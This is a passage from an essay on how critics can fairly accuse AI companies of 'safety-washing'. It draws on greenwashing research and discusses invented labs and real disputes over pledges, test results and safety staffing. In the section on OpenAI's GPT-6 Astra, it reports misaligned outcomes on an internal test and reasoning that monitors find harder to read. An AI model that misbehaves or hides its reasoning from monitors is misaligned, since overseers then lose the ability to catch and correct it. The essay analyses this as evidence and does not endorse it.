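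The duty to hold evidence is hard to transfer to accusations of safety-washing. If an advertiser can't show the FTC any basis for a claim, the agency can conclude that the advertiser had none. A blogger who emails a lab and gets no reply can't draw the same conclusion, because the lab may not answer bloggers.

Much of the work that critics call safety-washing is also not advertising. The FTC (2016) limits its enforcement policy to commercial speech, which it identifies using a 1980s case about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company had paid for a newspaper advertisement that discussed a medical study of heart disease without urging anyone to buy cigarettes. The commissioners rejected the argument that such a text could not be commercial speech. They considered whether the company had paid for the space, whether the text mentioned a product or its qualities, and whether the company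 had an economic motive. Under factors like these, the two papers by Anthropic's fellows are not advertisements, even if they contribute little to safety. A company that quotes a benchmark score in a chatbot's launch announcement would find it much harder to argue that the announcement is not advertising.

Consumer law protects buyers, but safety claims often have other audiences. A legislator who hears that a company's research makes new rules unnecessary isn't buying anything, and neither is a graduate student who chooses an employer by its reputation for safety. SB 53 is broader because its ban covers statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they affect a purchase. It could in principle apply to a research paper or testimony before a committee. A developer charged over a paper would probably reply that the US Constitution protects scientific argument more strongly than advertising.

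## What outsiders can fairly say without knowing motives

Journalists, customers and rival researchers can't subpoena a company's records, so they have to judge its safety claims from its announcements, any tests it publishes and sometimes their own trials of the product. A definition of safety-washing may be right about what the word means and still be unfair when they apply it, because they have to guess at facts that aren't public.

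### Three tests for a fair definition

A definition of safety-washing that outsiders can apply fairly should usually lead two observers who read the same public record to the same verdict. It should let the accused company answer the charge with evidence it could reasonably be expected to have. It should also seldom condemn a lab that worked carefully and failed.

A definition under which nobody ever safety-washed would pass all three tests, so it also matters which of the four invented labs each definition would count as safety-washing. The table lists the effect-based definition twice because comparing a claim with the result gives different verdicts from comparing it with the evidence the lab had at the time.

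| Definition | Do observers agree? | Can the accused answer? | Does it spare honest failures? | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Effect-based, by result | Yes, if they can count the result | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect-based, by evidence | Mostly, if the evidence is public | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only if the flaw was obvious | Yes |
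| Indifference | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Incentive-based | Seldom | Hardly ever | Not always | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |

Observers are unlikely to agree on which labs meet the intent-based definition. An observer who trusts companies will call Labs A, B and C honest, a cynic will call all three liars, and nothing in the public record will settle the disagreement. Lab C has test records to defend itself with, but Lab B has none, and a critic can't tell a lab that never ran a test from one that deleted the results. Accusing a lab of indifference raises the same problem, because most of the evidence for indifference can also be found at honest companies.

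An accusation based on the incentive-based definition is the hardest for a lab to answer, because the lab would have to show what its staff would have concluded if no money had depended on the result. It could point to studies by people with no stake in the result, but for most AI research there are few such people.

Judging a claim by its evidence works best overall, because an accused company knows what evidence to produce and a lab that tested competently is safe from the charge. Outsiders can fairly say only that a company has published nothing to support its claim, since it may hold evidence that it hasn't published.

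### When the accusation is part of the definition

These definitions all describe the company, but Seele and Gatti (2017) argue in *Greenwashing Revisited* that greenwashing also depends partly on an outside accusation. They sort cases by whether the company's message is misleading and whether anyone has accused the company.

| | Somebody accuses the company | Nobody accuses the company |
|---|---|---|
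| **The message is misleading** | Greenwashing | Potential greenwashing |
| **The message is accurate** | False greenwashing | No greenwashing |

*A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) gives examples of greenwashing and false greenwashing. The first, strictly a social version of greenwashing, comes from a 1997 business conference where a Nike representative showed a video of happy workers in a Vietnamese factory. Two days later, the New York Times reported that workers in Nike's Vietnamese plants were exposed to carcinogens at 177 times the safe level. The paper's example of false greenwashing is the banana company Chiquita, which announced that it was reducing pesticide use. Newspapers and broadcasters in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden dismissed this as empty talk, but some scholars argue that the critics expected the impossible,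 such as a large company giving up pesticides within weeks. An AI lab could be in Chiquita's position if it accurately reported a modest improvement and critics accused it of safety-washing because the larger problem remained.

The scheme gives strange results for the four labs. Until somebody complains, Labs A, B and C are only potential safety-washers, even though Lab A is already lying. Once somebody accuses Lab D, it becomes a case of false safety-washing because its figure is accurate, so a lab that set out to deceive the public looks like a victim. Labs B and C have no clear place once they are accused, because Gatti and colleagues describe genuine greenwashing as deliberate and false greenwashing as an accusation against an accurate message, but B and C published wrong figures without meaning to deceive. The reliance on intent is surprising, because Seele and Gatti had criticized other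 definitions for putting too much weight on the intention to mislead.

A more basic problem is that a critic can't use this definition to decide whether to accuse a company, because making the accusation would help to make it true. The scheme is more useful as a reminder of the harm accusations can do. Gatti and colleagues hold that a false accusation damages a company's legitimacy as much as a true one. They also cite a hoax of December 2004, in which an activist posing as a Dow Chemical spokesman on BBC World promised $12 billion for medical care, a clean-up and research after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. The disaster involved a company that Dow bought only in 2001. Dow's shares fell 4.24 percent in 23 minutes on the Frankfurt exchange, cutting its market value by about $2 billion. The hoax is an odd example of false greenwashing, because the activist made a false promise in Dow's name rather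 than accusing Dow of making one, but it shows how quickly a false report can lower a company's market value.

### A checklist that ignores motive

Nemes, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework to Assess Greenwashing*, tried to make such judgments more systematic by listing questions that anyone can ask about a green claim. Their definition of greenwashing covers communications and practices that, "intentionally or not", give people too good an impression of an organisation's environmental performance. None of the questions, which are printed in full in an earlier working paper by Nemes, Stabinsky and colleagues (2021), requires the user to find out what anybody intended. The closest is whether a claim's colours, images or layout are "designed to evoke" environmental feelings that overstate the benefit, but the user can answer this by looking at the advertisement.

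The working paper explains its "Lies" theme as outright lying, but the theme's only question is whether the claim is false according to objective evidence. Lab C's claim is false, so its honest staff would appear under "Lies".

To use the framework, a critic picks a claim and answers the questions that apply to it. If she can't find something out, such as a company's marketing budget, she can answer "unknown". Some questions also allow an intermediate answer, "likely greenwash". A single "yes" is enough for Nemes and colleagues to conclude that the organisation is to some extent involved in greenwashing. They considered weighting the questions but decided that any weighting would be subjective, so telling a lie counts no more than using jargon.

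Another question is whether a claim contains statements that are not based on robust, independent, verifiable and generally recognised evidence. The answer would be yes for all four labs. It would also be yes for a fifth lab that had tested its filter carefully and found that it blocked 99 of every 100 harmful requests, but had not paid an outsider to confirm the result.

The rule that one "yes" is enough makes such results likely. Suppose each question wrongly flags 10 percent of honest claims, and these mistakes are independent. The chance that an honest claim gets at least one "yes" is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent, with seven questions, and 1 − 0.9²⁸, or 95 percent, with the 28 questions in the 2022 version. Real questions overlap and users skip many of them, so the true rate will be lower, but a long list combined with this rule will still flag many honest companies.

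Trellis' *Why greenwashing studies create a catch-22 for companies* describes two studies that found problems with almost all the claims they examined. Jennifer Jacquet of the University of Miami and her colleagues applied a modified set of the questions to more than 1,200 statements by 33 large meat and dairy companies, and classed 98 percent as greenwashing. Another study found that 96 percent of the climate commitments of 3,500 companies failed at least one of seven indicators. Many of these commitments may well be misleading, but readers can't use a measure that catches almost every claim to see which companies are worse than others. Jacquet acknowledges that the claims are "not equal", and says such surveys can serve as a benchmark for later changes. Katie Anderson of the Environmental Defense Fund, a US non-profit, worries that the approach penalises companies for honestly reporting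 small steps.

Trellis also notes that researchers often write cautiously of "indicators" or "greenwashing risk", while a New Scientist headline about Jacquet's paper called 98 percent of the pledges greenwashing. Researchers sometimes drop this caution too. The online version, Climate Social Science Network's *Greenwashing Assessment Framework*, tells users that if the answer to a question is yes, "the claim is greenwashing". Nemes and colleagues cite a review of 500 websites by consumer regulators as showing that about 40 percent of green claims were greenwash, whereas the British government's own headline was that 40 percent "could be misleading".

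A user who follows the online questions mechanically can also condemn good conduct. One question asks whether people can challenge a certification scheme through an adequate complaints procedure, and on the page run by the Climate Social Science Network, "yes" counts as proof of greenwashing. The 2021 version asked whether the scheme *failed* to provide such a procedure, so somebody probably reversed the wording by accident. Most users would notice, but a program that counted answers would record the good procedure as greenwashing. *Testing the greenwashing assessment framework* (Hill, Nemes and colleagues, 2025) reports the framework's first empirical test and proposes a revision.

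For AI claims, it would be better to report each answer on such a list separately and leave out the overall verdict. Saying that the fifth lab has published no independent test would be accurate, and readers would not take it as an accusation of fraud.

### One suspicious sign among a hundred labs

Critics often treat a lack of published evidence as a sign of deceit. Suppose 10 of 100 labs are deceiving the public about their safety work. Eight of them publish no evidence for their claims, perhaps because it would expose them. Of the other 90 labs, 36 also publish none, because they are short of staff, fear helping attackers or never thought of it. In this example, 8 of the 44 labs that publish no evidence are deceiving the public.

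| | Deceivers | Other labs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish no evidence | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Publish some evidence | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| **Total** | **10** | **90** | **100** |

A critic who looks for labs without published evidence will find 44, of which 8 are deceptive. The lack of published evidence is a warning sign, since it raises the probability of deceit from 10 percent to 18 percent. But if she calls all 44 labs deceptive, she will be wrong about 36 of them. She can accurately say that none of the 44 has published evidence.

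The result depends heavily on how common deceit is. If 50 of the 100 labs were deceivers, 40 deceivers and 20 other labs would publish nothing, so two in three silent labs would be deceivers. Nobody knows the real proportion for AI companies. Reasonable people who start with different opinions of the industry can therefore disagree about whether a silent lab is lying.

More evidence can make an accusation of deceit more reliable. Suppose the critic tests the filters of the 44 silent labs, finds that they all fall short of what the labs claimed, and sends each lab her results. Six of the eight deceivers leave their old figures online without comment, as do two of the 36 other labs. Deceivers now make up 75 percent of the labs that ignored her, but if she accused all eight of deceit, she would still be wrong about two.

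A sign also loses its value when deceivers know that critics are looking for it. If enough deceivers published token reports that only 40 percent of them stayed silent, 4 of the 40 silent labs would be deceivers. That is 10 percent, the same share as among all labs, so silence would not help identify deceivers.

### What the public record can show

Critics can look for five things without guessing at anyone's motives. Each can be missing for innocent reasons.

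| What to look for | At a lab with a good record | A possible innocent reason for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | It states a figure and the kind of request it covers | Nobody can yet measure the risk |
| Evidence held | It says when it ran the test, on how many requests and with what result | Publishing details would help attackers |
| Limits disclosed | It says that the test used only blunt requests | The staff didn't know about the limit |
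| Outside checks | Independent testers chose their own requests | A small lab can't afford them |
| Correction after bad news | It changes 99 to 60 when somebody shows it the error | It disputes the critic's test and says why |

Correction is often the most informative, because it has a downside for the lab and the lab can't prepare for it by polishing the original announcement. It is also the slowest, because somebody has to find an error first. An outside check is more informative if the testers chose the questions and could publish a bad result without the lab's permission.

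Outsiders can grade companies, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, does in its AI Safety Index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition. The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, which they called "moving the goalposts".

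A grade depends on what the evaluators think a responsible company should do, so a company can get a C+ without having claimed to deserve better. To establish safety-washing, somebody would have to compare the grade with what the company told the public. The finding about weakened commitments is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with the old and new documents can compare them, and the institute's campaigning is a reason to do so.

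Researchers can also put claims on record before anyone disputes them. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed X-Risk Sheets, short questionnaires about existential risk that researchers can attach to their papers. The questions cover, for example, how the work is meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI, whether it improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might make things worse. Some require written answers and others only a ticked box.

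The obvious objection is that authors will treat the sheet as paperwork. Once they have finished a paper, they will look for some connection to safety, copy phrases from other sheets and tick whatever looks best. A deceiver can do this as easily as an honest researcher, so a completed sheet is hardly evidence that the work is safe. If journals required sheets, every lab would have them. An official-looking form might even make weak research more persuasive.

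The objection is right about sheets as evidence, but a sheet can still be useful as a claim. The LessWrong commenters who argued about the Anthropic fellows' papers had to work out for themselves how the research was supposed to make AI safer. If the fellows had written this down, critics could have attacked the argument without discussing anybody's sincerity, and the fellows could have defended it. Written answers are much better for this than ticked boxes, and the question about possible harm is the most useful because answering it requires authors to argue against themselves. Journals could also ask for the sheets before the research starts, since it is harder to invent a purpose for results that don't exist yet.

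### Three disputed cases

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's defence is that it announced the change openly.

The open announcement is evidence against one kind of deceit, letting people think the pledge still held. It doesn't show whether the company ever meant to keep the pledge, and outsiders can't easily find that out, because they don't know whether the company was ever close to having to pause. Anthropic cites competition, which could be a safety reason if a pause would only let less careful companies take the lead, or a commercial one if a pause would lose it customers. Either reason could lead to the same decision, so the incentive-based definition can't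 settle the case. The company is more open to criticism over its smaller commitment about deleting model weights, because the documents alone show that it dropped this commitment without mentioning it.

Under the checklist of Nemes and colleagues, an organisation engages in "political spin" if it lobbies against the kind of law it claims to favour. The allegation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI bills would fall into this category. But two observers could disagree about whether it applies if one considers the company's support for SB 53 and the other considers any pressure it put on legislators while they were writing the bill.

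OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra are a contrasting case. The company published its finding that misaligned outcomes on its internal test fell from 18.8 to 3.4 percent, and also its finding that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Readers can therefore consider the two together. If monitors reading Astra's reasoning caught none of its misbehaviour, 3.4 percent of outcomes on tasks like those in the test would be misaligned and uncaught. The previous model would have had a lower rate only if monitors had caught more than 82 percent of its misaligned outcomes, since 18 percent of 18.8 is about 3.4.

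Astra may still be less safe in ways this calculation leaves out. If OpenAI's graders relied partly on the model's reasoning to recognise misaligned outcomes, some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour they no longer noticed. An internal test may also differ from ordinary use. What OpenAI published therefore supports the claim that Astra did better on this test, but the claim that it is safer overall would need more evidence. OpenAI's disclosure of the bad result is evidence against indifference.

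In the third case, the critics had to rely on an estimate. A Bloomberg Opinion column published by Mint in March 2026 reported that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of the labs' more than 11,000 employees. The labs had declined to give the columnist figures, so a London firm called Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including some people with general job titles and fellows on temporary contracts, but the columnist acknowledged that it had probably missed some staff.

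OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, and again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 people for Anthropic "materially understates" how many work on reducing risks. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority. xAI did not reply.

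The column meets most of the five standards better than the companies' replies do. It gives a specific number, explains where the number came from and states its limits. Anthropic's objection is still reasonable, because an engineer who spends half her time on safety may not have a job title that shows it. But the company could settle the matter by publishing a count and explaining whom it included. Even double the estimate would be less than 7 percent of the staff.

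Headcount is also a poor measure of results. According to the column, a core team of about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, at a company of about 4,000. A small safety team might likewise achieve more than a large one. Headcount bears more directly on whether safety is a priority, though priorities also involve money, computing power and authority. The column also notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research when it announced a team for the purpose, and that it dissolved the team within a year. That promise is easier to use than headcount because an outsider can ask how much computing power the research received, and OpenAI can answer with a number.

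The columnist concluded that the companies' secrecy about staffing suggests safety may not be the priority they claim. This is possible, but companies also keep staffing figures from competitors, so their silence is weak evidence of what they care about.

| Definition | Anthropic drops its pause pledge | OpenAI's results for Astra | Safety staff at four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | Unproven; the open announcement counts against it | Unproven; the disclosure counts against it | Unproven |
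| Effect-based, by result | A gap for anyone who still relies on the pledge | None shown on the test; unknown in ordinary use | Can't be judged from headcount |
| Effect-based, by evidence | Yes, if Anthropic had reason to doubt that it could keep the pledge | No, if the claim is limited to the test | "Top priority" has no published support in these replies |
| Indifference | Unproven | Unlikely | Unproven; the missing figures are a weak sign |
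| Incentive-based | Plausible, but a safety motive fits too | No clear sign | Plausible, but untested |

The public record justifies criticism in the first and third cases, but it doesn't justify calling anyone a liar in any of them.

### Unsupported, careless, deceptive

Critics could use a different word for each of these charges and demand more evidence for the stronger ones. A claim is *unsupported* if the published evidence doesn't back it up and the company has had a chance to supply more. It is *careless* if there is also evidence that the company didn't check it properly, such as an employee's admission that nobody had run a test, or a published test with a flaw any competent tester would have seen. It is *deceptive* if somebody responsible for it didn't believe it and published it to make others believe it. To show this, a critic needs something like an internal report that gives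 Lab A's figure as 60.

Without access to the labs' records, a critic could call the claims of all four labs unsupported. With access, she could call Labs A and D deceptive and Lab B careless. Lab C would be careless only if the flaw in its test was obvious. A critic who has tested the filters can also call the figures of Labs A, B and C false, but that is a separate judgment because it describes the filter and not how the lab behaved. American regulators also apply "deceptive" to honest mistakes, so "dishonest" would be clearer for readers who know advertising law.

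One drawback of this vocabulary is that it treats some liars leniently. In the example of the 100 labs, the eight silent deceivers would at first receive the same mild label as 36 other labs. But the label makes clear what they need to produce, and their response gives the critic better evidence. If a deceiver publishes an invented test, the critic can check it.

A stronger objection is that these distinctions will all be lost if critics keep using the word "safety-washing". The word sounds like a charge of lying, and others may drop a critic's qualifications when they repeat it, as the New Scientist headline did with the researchers'. Calling something "unsupported safety-washing" won't solve this, because the noun is a more serious accusation than the adjective. The term "accidental safetywashing", proposed in the LessWrong dispute, had the same problem.

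The word "safety-washing" is short and memorable, and it groups together many small exaggerations that companies might otherwise dismiss one at a time. A company can ignore a blog post that calls one of its claims unsupported more easily than a headline that accuses it of safety-washing. But the headline gets attention partly because it suggests dishonesty, and a critic who hasn't shown dishonesty isn't entitled to that attention. She can keep the word for cases where she has evidence of deceit, or at least of indifference to the truth, and otherwise write that a claim is false or unsupported. If she uses it more broadly, she should say next to the accusation that she isn't claiming anybody lied.
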